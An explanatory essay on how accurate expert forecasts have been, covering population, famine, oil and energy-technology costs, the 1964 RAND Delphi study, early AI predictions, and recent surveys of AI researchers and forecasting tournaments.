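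Population grows quickly in the delay between the fall in death rates and the fall in birth rates. The UN's demographers underestimated both falls, first in deaths and then in births. The National Research Council found that in most regions life expectancy rose faster than forecasters expected. The exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where forecasts made twenty years ahead overestimated life expectancy by almost five years, partly because of AIDS.

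Forecasters missed the baby boom, a large change in behaviour that increased population growth. Their errors were therefore not all on the gloomy side, as they would have been if forecasters had simply underestimated people's capacity to relieve pressure.

Oil price forecasts were wrong in both directions because the market can respond to cheap oil as well as to expensive oil. After 1986, low prices discouraged companies from looking for new fields, and Americans bought heavier cars. When Chinese demand then surged, there was little spare capacity, and the forecasts that official agencies had made around 2000 were far too low. In a commodity market, adaptation tends to pull the price back from either extreme, so forecasts that an extreme will last are usually too high when prices start high and too low when they start low. No such mechanism pulls birth rates back towards replacement.

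### Forecasts of energy technology costs

Specialists have also badly underestimated how fast a technology would improve. Energy planners need to estimate the future costs of technologies such as solar panels, and they often use expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give a middle estimate, plus low and high estimates with stated probabilities. Surveys about AI use a similar format.

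The alternative is to fit a curve to past costs. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost depends on X, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = a × X^(−b)

Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), a fixed percentage cut. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost depends on time t instead:

cost = c × e^(−mt)

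If X grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's formula gives a cost proportional to e^(−bgt). That is Moore's law with m = b × g, so the two laws differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws of technological progress on 62 technologies by hindcasting. They fitted a curve to data up to some past year and checked it against later data. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind.

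Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert forecasts of energy technology costs alongside forecasts from four statistical models, some based on production and some on time. They made the model forecasts and took the expert forecasts from various past years, then compared both with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water.

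| | Result for the six technologies |
|---|---|
| Which median was closer to the 2019 cost? | The models' in five, the experts' in one |
| Whose 5–95% range contained the 2019 cost more often? | The models', by a wide margin |
| Direction of error | Medians too high in five |

Expert and model forecasts both underestimated progress, though the models did better. Meng and colleagues attribute the underestimates to changes that affected the whole energy sector, such as climate policies, so the six results are not independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, written by the research centre to which one of the team belongs, warns against concluding that models are better in general. In the same period, specialists expected nuclear power to become cheaper than it did.

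Wind power is the best-documented failure. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 163 leading specialists in 2015. By 2019–20, costs were below even the experts' low estimates, which they had given a 10% chance, according to Berkeley Lab, the American laboratory where several of the survey team worked. The laboratory estimated that each doubling of output had recently cut onshore wind costs by two to four times as much as the long-term trend, so extrapolating that trend would also have missed the fall in costs.

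Forecasts for batteries were even further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, whose average price for battery packs in 2050 was about $100 per kilowatt-hour. The market reached that price in 2024, 26 years earlier.

The same paper shows that using curves also requires judgement. Batteries have become 28% cheaper with each doubling of production, and production has grown by 60% a year. From these trends the paper projects a price of $27 in 2050. But the price would fall from $100 to $27 after about four doublings, which would take only six or seven years at 60% growth a year. The projection therefore depends on growth slowing sharply, and forecasters have to judge when that will happen. *The structure of technological learning* similarly shows that equally defensible versions of the curve for electrolysers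 give very different projections.

The successes of trend curves also come from a somewhat selective sample. Researchers have long records of costs mainly for technologies that companies kept making, and companies tend to drop the ones that do not get cheaper.

Experts still have useful knowledge about technologies without a long record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much engineers must customise it for each site. Researchers then use the history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. When they checked the method against solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. The experts were describing equipment they knew, which is easier than predicting its price.

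### How much was groupthink?

If forecasters copy one another, their forecasts should cluster more tightly than their errors justify and change at about the same time. Both patterns are common in the record, but either could have another cause.

The clustering is clear in the oil forecasts of the early 1980s, where the whole 1983 panel and all ten models put the price for 2000 too high. Official ranges were also too narrow. When the National Research Council checked the UN's projections for seven world regions, a region's population fell between the high and low projections less than 20% of the time five years ahead, and about 40% of the time at twenty years or more. Because the UN's range comes from one office, this shows overconfidence but can't tell us whether forecasters imitated each other.

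A standard formula shows how little agreement is worth when forecasters share their errors. If n equally good forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With 61 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 61 ÷ 31, or about two. But the formula gives the same answer whether the correlation comes from copying or from a shared starting price.

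Revisions raise the same difficulty. The oil panel cut its forecast for 2000 sharply in the early 1980s. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in the repeated wind survey in 2020 expected costs half as high as the 2015 group had predicted. In both cases, the forecasters had all just watched the same price fall, so independent, sensible people would have revised together too.

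A sharper test is to look at several successive revisions. If forecasters already use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they are giving up the old assumption a little at a time. The UN has lowered its population projection for 2100 three times in a row, but this is weak evidence, because three coin tosses come up the same way one time in four.

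The most direct evidence comes from a survey, described by Craig and colleagues, in which the policy analyst Martin Greenberger and his team asked nearly 200 prominent energy specialists to grade energy studies of the 1970s from A to E. Specialists who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for quality, while those who put the environment first gave it an A−. The studies that specialists generally rated highly tended to repeat ideas they already accepted.

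The growth-minded specialists therefore dismissed the work with the most accurate total. They had some reason to, since Lovins was badly wrong about renewable energy. The survey also shows that the field was split into two camps, each judging studies largely by their conclusions, with no single consensus that everyone was afraid to question. Opinion could also change quickly. Greenberger's team wrote about one study that had argued for energy conservation, "Its heresy became the new orthodoxy within four years."

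Forecasters may also agree because they have similar employers. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast continued rapid growth in electricity demand as part of its case for nuclear power plants. In 1973 President Nixon presented a graph of American oil imports falling to zero by 1980. It was based on little or no analysis, and imports rose. Craig and colleagues think sponsors influence forecasts more often than people like to believe.

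For famine, nobody polled the food specialists, so there is no clustering to measure.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

People sometimes act on a forecast and so prevent what it predicts. Lester Brown's 1965 estimate of India's grain shortfall probably had this effect, since it led to huge shipments of American wheat. The energy forecasts of the 1970s may partly have had it too. Interviews with policymakers found that some of these forecasts had influenced policy, and Congress introduced fuel economy standards for cars in 1975. But expensive oil would have reduced energy use anyway, and nobody can say exactly how much of the saving came from the warnings.

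Warnings that lead governments to prevent a disaster distort any count of false alarms. Suppose experts issue ten warnings, six of which describe disasters that would happen if nobody acted, and governments prevent four of the six. Observers then see two disasters and eight apparent false alarms, so the experts seem to have been right 20% of the time when they were right 60% of the time.

Physical science can sometimes show what would have happened if a warning had been ignored. Atmospheric scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world without that agreement and found that about two thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The chemistry is the same whatever governments do, so the simulation is a reasonable guide to what they avoided.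 Food and energy markets don't follow such fixed laws. Craig and colleagues argue that long-range energy models cannot be properly validated because the relationships they describe change over time.

Forecasters can make their warnings easier to score by giving two numbers in advance, one assuming governments act and one assuming they do not. Only one can be checked, but the forecaster cannot choose afterwards which one they meant.

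Forecasts can also help make themselves true. A government that expects cheap solar power is more likely to subsidise it. Manufacturers then make more panels, and under Wright's law the cost falls. Forecasts of high costs could have the opposite effect and delay the fall in cost.

### Causes by case

| Case | Direction of error | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Western populations, forecast in the 1930s and 1940s | Too low | Extrapolation of low birth rates, then assumption drag |
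| World population in 2000, forecast by the UN from 1958 | Slightly too high | Families adapted faster than past trends suggested |
| Mass famine, forecast in 1967–68 | Far too many deaths | Discounted adaptation, and treating famine as a shortage of total food |
| Exhaustion of copper, calculated in 1972 | Too early | Fixed reserves and constant growth in use |
| American oil output, forecast in 1956 | Peak date right, later output too low | New drilling techniques |
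| American energy use in 2000, forecast in the 1970s | Too high | Extrapolation of the link between energy and economic growth |
| Oil price in 2000, forecast in the early 1980s | Far too high | Shared starting price and inputs, and underestimated slow adaptation |
| Oil price in 2010, forecast around 2000 | Far too low | Expectation that cheap oil would last |
| Energy technology costs in 2019, forecast over the previous decade | Mostly too high | Policies and rising production sped up progress beyond past trends |

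## How did experts of the 1960s and 1970s forecast machine intelligence?

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, asked panels of experts to forecast both world population and the abilities of machines. The panels answered in the same months and used the same method, so their errors are unusually easy to compare. The population forecast was too low, and most of the forecasts about machines gave dates that were too early, some by decades.

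### The RAND study

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a Delphi study that Gordon and Helmer organised, with six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the demographer John Durand, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

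Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For the science panel they worked like this:

1. Members proposed inventions that the world needed and could develop within 50 years. The organisers reduced the proposals to 49.
2. Members gave the probability of each invention arriving in each of several periods. From these answers the organisers worked out the year by which each person gave it an even chance.
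3. The organisers told members where opinion stood so far. Anyone who disagreed with the majority had to say why.
4. Members read a summary of the minority's reasons and gave a final date.

Gordon and Helmer reported the median date and interquartile range for each event. The population panel instead estimated future population, birth rates and death rates.

The panels were small and their membership kept changing. Gordon and Helmer's attendance figures imply that 23 people answered at least one population questionnaire, but only four of them answered all four. On the automation panel, four out of 26 answered every questionnaire.

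### The population panel

| Year | Panel's median forecast | Current UN figure | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | 4.8 billion | −10% |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.15 billion | −17% |
| 2100 | about 8 billion | 10.2 billion (projection) | −22% |

The panel expected the world to gain about 2 billion people between 1963 and 2000, but the actual gain was nearly 3 billion. The UN's 1958 projection of the population in 2000 was off by less than 4%.

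*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own brief look back, puts the population error at about 80 years, because the world already had 7.8 billion people in 2020. World population passed 8 billion in November 2022. Measuring the error in years makes the forecast look worse than it was, because when growth is levelling off, the last billion takes decades to arrive and a modest error in the number becomes a large error in the date. The figure for 2100 may turn out closer than the one for 2000, since IHME projects 8.8 billion for 2100.

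The panel deliberately forecast a smaller population than the past trend implied. For the next 87 years, the whole interquartile range of its forecasts lay below Gordon and Helmer's extrapolation of past growth. Members thought population would depend mainly on how widely people accepted birth control, how fast medicine progressed, and how well the world produced and distributed food. They were more confident that cheap contraceptives would exist than that people would use them.

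The panel's birth and death rates suggest that its population forecast was too low because it underestimated how fast death rates would fall, not because it put too much faith in birth control. Members expected the world's birth rate to fall from 36 per 1,000 people to between 15 and 26 by 2050, and it was already in that range by the mid-1990s. They expected the death rate to fall from 19 per 1,000 to between 10 and 17 by 2050, and it reached 10 in the early 1980s. The starting rates were also wrong, because they implied growth of 1.7% a year when the true rate was about 2%.

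The panel was also one of the few polled about famine in the 1960s. Only a minority expected it, and the median forecast was that population would level off without it. Gordon and Helmer doubted that this confidence would have lasted through another round or two of argument. The science panel expected synthetic protein and large-scale ocean farming to supply much of the extra food around the turn of the century. Farmers grew it on land instead, and fish and other seafood still provide little more than 1% of the world's calories.

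### Forecasts about machines

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers track all aircraft for air traffic control | 1974 | About 1975 for controlled flights in the United States | Almost none |
| Direct links from shops to banks | 1974 or 1975 | Common from the 1980s | About 10 years too early |
| Automatic translation | 1972 | Rough output by 1970, fluent general text after 2016 | None, or more than 40 years too early |
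| Office automation displaces a quarter of the work force | 1975 | Office employment was still growing | At least 25 years too early |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 2023, for verbal questions | About 33 years too early |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | Has not happened by December 2026 | At least 16 years too early |

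The panels forecast most accurately for tasks in which a machine followed fixed rules with clean data, such as tracking aircraft, and least accurately for tasks that required understanding.

The translation forecasts show how much a score can depend on wording. In 1970 the US Air Force began using a program that turned Russian scientific papers into rough English, so a generous grader would count the forecast of automated translation as correct. Bauman lists automated translators among the predictions that came true, without considering when they did. But the automation panel separately forecast grammatically correct translation for later in the 1970s, and that took another four decades.

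The field's confidence collapsed within two years of the study. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, recounts that in 1966 an official American committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon. The government then cancelled its funding for the research. The British AI researcher Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, attributed the trouble to researchers' assumption that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. He used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. Someone translating this into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", and can tell which is right only by knowing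 something about politics.

It is unclear whether the quarter in the office forecast means a quarter of office staff or of all workers, but the forecast was wrong either way. The number of clerical workers in the United States grew by about half between 1960 and 1975. Office employment began to shrink only after 2000, and by 2023 it had fallen by about a fifth.

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought automation would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. One participant in the study objected that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment". American unemployment was lower in 1969 than in 1964.

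The middle half of the panel's answers to the IQ question fell between 1984 and 2000. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test, and it scored 155. Some of the questions may have been in its training data, and models took a little longer to do well on tests that rely on diagrams. The panel had asked for a machine that could answer printed questions, "possibly accompanied by diagrams", so 2023 is the earliest year in which such a machine could fairly be said to exist.

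The experts were also overconfident. For many events, Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which they were 90% sure the event would have happened. That date was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave the event an even chance. They gave the IQ test an even chance within 26 years, which puts the 90% date 47 years away, in about 2011. The typical respondent would therefore have been surprised to see the question still open in 2012.

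### Did repeated rounds improve the answers?

Answers generally converged when Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once. The final interquartile range was typically about five eighths as wide as the original, and 73% as wide on the automation panel. Gordon and Helmer give the medians and ranges round by round for three questions, and enough time has passed to check all three forecasts, though the outcomes of the first two are judgement calls.

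| Question | First answer | Second answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) | 2000, when French doctors reported treating children with an inherited immune disease |
| Widespread, accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) | About 1990, with antidepressants such as Prozac |
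| A machine with an IQ above 150 | about 2030 (a quarter or more said never) | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2023 |

The later rounds brought the first two medians closer to the truth but made the machine forecast worse, because the second range included 2023 and the final one ended in 2000.

Gordon and Helmer also changed the question between rounds. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, but replaced this with the IQ test because respondents were interpreting it differently. The median forecast moved about 35 years earlier, and much of that shift came from setting an easier milestone for a machine to reach. The panel changed too, with 10 people answering in the first round and 19 in the last.

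The forecast of world population in 2000 is the clearest case in which debate did not improve the estimates. Brown (1968), who had helped to analyse the study, used this question in *Delphi Process* to illustrate the method. Members with low estimates cited birth control, prosperity, education, and deaths from war and disease, while those with high estimates cited medical advances, slow acceptance of birth control, and better farming and distribution. The argument about medical advances was right, and members with low estimates had the chance to read it. But Gordon and Helmer found no significant difference between the first and last population curves, though they warned that membership had changed too much for the comparison to mean much.

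Brown also describes two controlled tests. In 1964 RAND staff answered almanac questions whose answers the organisers could look up. One group answered four times and saw the group's results between rounds. A control group answered twice with no feedback. Brown measured error as the sum, over all questions, of

|log(x ÷ T)|

where x is the group's median answer and T the true one, so an answer twice too high counts the same as one half as large as it should be. Feedback produced a tighter consensus but no gain in accuracy when the researchers compared the two groups' second-round answers.

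In the other test, Robert Campbell asked students in two graduate seminars to forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Half of each seminar used Delphi and half could talk freely among themselves, and the Delphi groups were more accurate. This suggests that Delphi can beat open discussion for forecasts a few months ahead. It doesn't show that feedback helps people who would otherwise have answered alone, or that Delphi's advantage extends to forecasts 30 years ahead.

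### Sackman's critique

By the early 1970s, companies and governments around the world had run hundreds of Delphi studies. Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 of these studies and related publications in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that institutions should stop using it until experiments had validated it.

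Several of his objections fit the 1964 study well. He complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and organisers who had no consistent rule for deciding who counted as an expert. He cited considerable evidence that laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable answers, and he thought the convergence was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Gordon and Helmer had already conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views. One of their participants preferred a single expert to several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers".

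However, Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with rival methods such as trend extrapolation, a comparison that planners choosing a method would want. He also acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many studies were badly run, but that their faults should not count against the technique itself. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, does not answer Sackman directly, but argues that long-range forecasts are useful if they help planners tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

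The evidence on convergence supports Sackman on one important point, that a narrow range after four rounds is a poor guide to how near the truth the panel is. A planner who read the final range for the IQ machine as a measure of accuracy would have been badly misled.

### Michie's survey

In the same article, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly across that range, the median respondent expected human-level machines around 2014.

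Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of these forecasts had not yet failed, which hardly fits early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The best AI models of 2026 outperform most adults at a wide range of intellectual work but still can't do some things an ordinary adult can, so one could reasonably argue either way about whether the forecast event has happened. The 59% who expected it within 50 years, by 2022, were too early in either case, and the rest were right or have not yet been shown wrong.

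The poll has serious limits. Respondents do not seem to have given probabilities, so their confidence is unknown. The sample was small, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

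### Bolder predictions by individuals

The famous predictions of the period were mostly the personal opinions of a few founders of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. But humans can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job, and Simon explicitly predicted that machines would be able to. His forecast of which jobs would be hardest to automate has held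 up much better than his date.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A more extreme prediction often attributed to him, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, was that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who is reported to have expected an intelligent system in "four to 400 years". Muehlhauser could trace that view only to the late 1970s and after, so it may not reflect what either man thought in 1970.

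The founders were bolder than Michie's respondents partly because they spoke earlier. Simon made his predictions before the failure of machine translation, and Michie's respondents answered six years after it. The RAND automation panel's outlook was between the two. It expected its IQ machine ten years later than Simon expected machines that could do any work. The British mathematician I. J. Good moved his own forecasts later. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to improve its own design would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

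## How accurate have surveys of AI experts been so far?

Unlike the respondents in Michie's 1972 poll, AI specialists surveyed since 2016 have given probabilities, as well as dates by which machines would manage particular tasks. Many of those dates have now passed. They were mostly too late for language and programming, decades too late for mathematics, and too early for robots and several games. Nobody can yet score the specialists' best-known forecast, the year when machines will be able to do everything human workers do. But their answers change so much with the wording of the question that this forecast is a weak guide on its own.

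### Three rounds of ESPAI

AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI in 2016 with researchers from Oxford and Yale. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey used the same two conferences but invited only a random selection of authors, because another team was surveying the rest (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 survey added four more conferences and journals.

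| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) concerns every occupation. Each year in the table comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves, so respondents who have hardly thought about the subject count as much as those who have studied it. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

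AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since in the 2016 survey neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Respondents' forecasts varied with where they had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The same pattern appeared in 2022 and 2023. These researchers read the same papers and publish at the same conferences, so a gap of 44 years must come mostly from something other than technical knowledge.

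The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because that year's respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

The 2016 group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it had not arrived by December 2026. An event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this is almost no evidence of whether the group's 50% date is accurate.

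### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived in 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines could also do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive at about the same time. Yet the 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI, and the gap was even larger in the two earlier rounds.

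The two groups of respondents can't have been very different, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only respondents who saw the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who saw the full automation of labor (FAOL) question first had to predict when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.

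The second difference seems the more likely cause, because the assumption about science could explain a gap of seven decades only if respondents thought a collapse of science was very likely. Thinking about surgeons and then about the hardest job to automate brings up obstacles that people don't think of when they read "every task". In 2016, European, Asian and North American respondents all put the automation of AI research at least 80 years away, although the combined HLMI forecast was that machines would do every task, including AI research, within 45 years.

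A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI has a given chance of arriving expect it much sooner than those asked for its chance of arriving by a given year, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

| What respondents gave in 2023 | Years until human level | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: years for given probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
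| HLMI: probabilities for given years | 34 | 2057 |
| HLMI: both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |
| How far their own area of AI had come since they joined it, extended at the same pace | 19 | 2042 |
| FAOL: both versions combined | 93 | 2116 |

Respondents evidently work out a date on the spot rather than reporting one they already had in mind, and the question influences what they think about. Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the combined forecasts.

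Changes between AI Impacts' surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Whatever distorts the answers presumably did so in both years, so it is fair to conclude that AI researchers came to expect faster progress.

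### The dated milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, which are the best test of whether AI researchers can forecast their own field. For each task, at least 24 people estimated when it would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the definition of "feasible", he counted the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 milestones in that period, and that ten had been reached.

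He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore then recalculated the score as if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gave about 0.27, or to come 1.5 times as soon, which gave 0.29. The experts' overall pace was therefore about right up to early 2023.

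The experts were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, the same as the experts. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that most of the experts' success came from guessing how many milestones would be reached. They had given at least even odds to eight milestones, and four of those happened. The four that didn't were folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft II, beating the best players at Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Six milestones arrived before the date by which the experts had given them even odds, and most of those six involved language or code.

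The next table uses the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues published for the 2016 round, and some of the outcomes are judgement calls.

| Task | Even odds by | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by early 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Almost none |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by early 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
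| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | 2022 at the latest | At least 2 years too late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 on a generous reading | Up to 5 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2026 at the latest | At least 24 years too late |
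| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 on a generous reading | About 33 years too late |

People can disagree about whether a result meets a survey milestone, as they did with Atari and poker. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a "human baseline" on all 57 standard Atari games. *Atari early*, a blog post by a member of the survey's team, counts this as probably meeting the milestone, but three years later Levermore marked it as unmet. In poker, a program beat elite professionals in 2019, but one reader of the post objected that the World Series involves a lot of luck and many weak players, whom the program was not built to exploit.

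The errors in the mathematics forecasts don't depend on who judges them. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, so they could certainly match the best students in a contest whose questions have known answers. The last row also requires AI to work "routinely" and "autonomously", so a sceptic could still deny that AI has met it, but the forecast of 2059 will almost certainly turn out to be decades too late.

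The large errors in the table are all forecasts that were too late, partly because a forecast for 2050 can have been proven wrong by now only if the milestone has already been reached. The milestones that experts expected by early 2023 are a fairer test, and on those the experts were too early about as often as too late.

Researchers were no more optimistic about such tasks in the next two rounds. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the 2016 forecasts with those from the later rounds and found that 15 had moved to later dates. Some of these tasks had arguably become possible in the meantime. A forecast curve that starts on the day of the survey gives a future date even to a milestone that machines have already reached.

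The 2023 respondents repeated the mistake about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. AI solved two of the most famous open problems within about three years of the survey.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

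Four of these questions were about AI. Three were about the tests MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
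|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so the record is closer to one large surprise than to four. The surprise was larger for the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting skill, than for the specialists, who knew the field. If the results had been independent, the specialists' probabilities would have implied a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' probabilities a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

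That advantage did not hold across all 38 questions in the tournament, on which superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin but failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, though it still did not beat extending the trend.

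The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI did not come from a general habit of expecting technology to move slowly. For 2024, the median specialist forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. The median specialist also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

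### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a fixed panel, called LEAP, about AI every month or so. The panel began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. A typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

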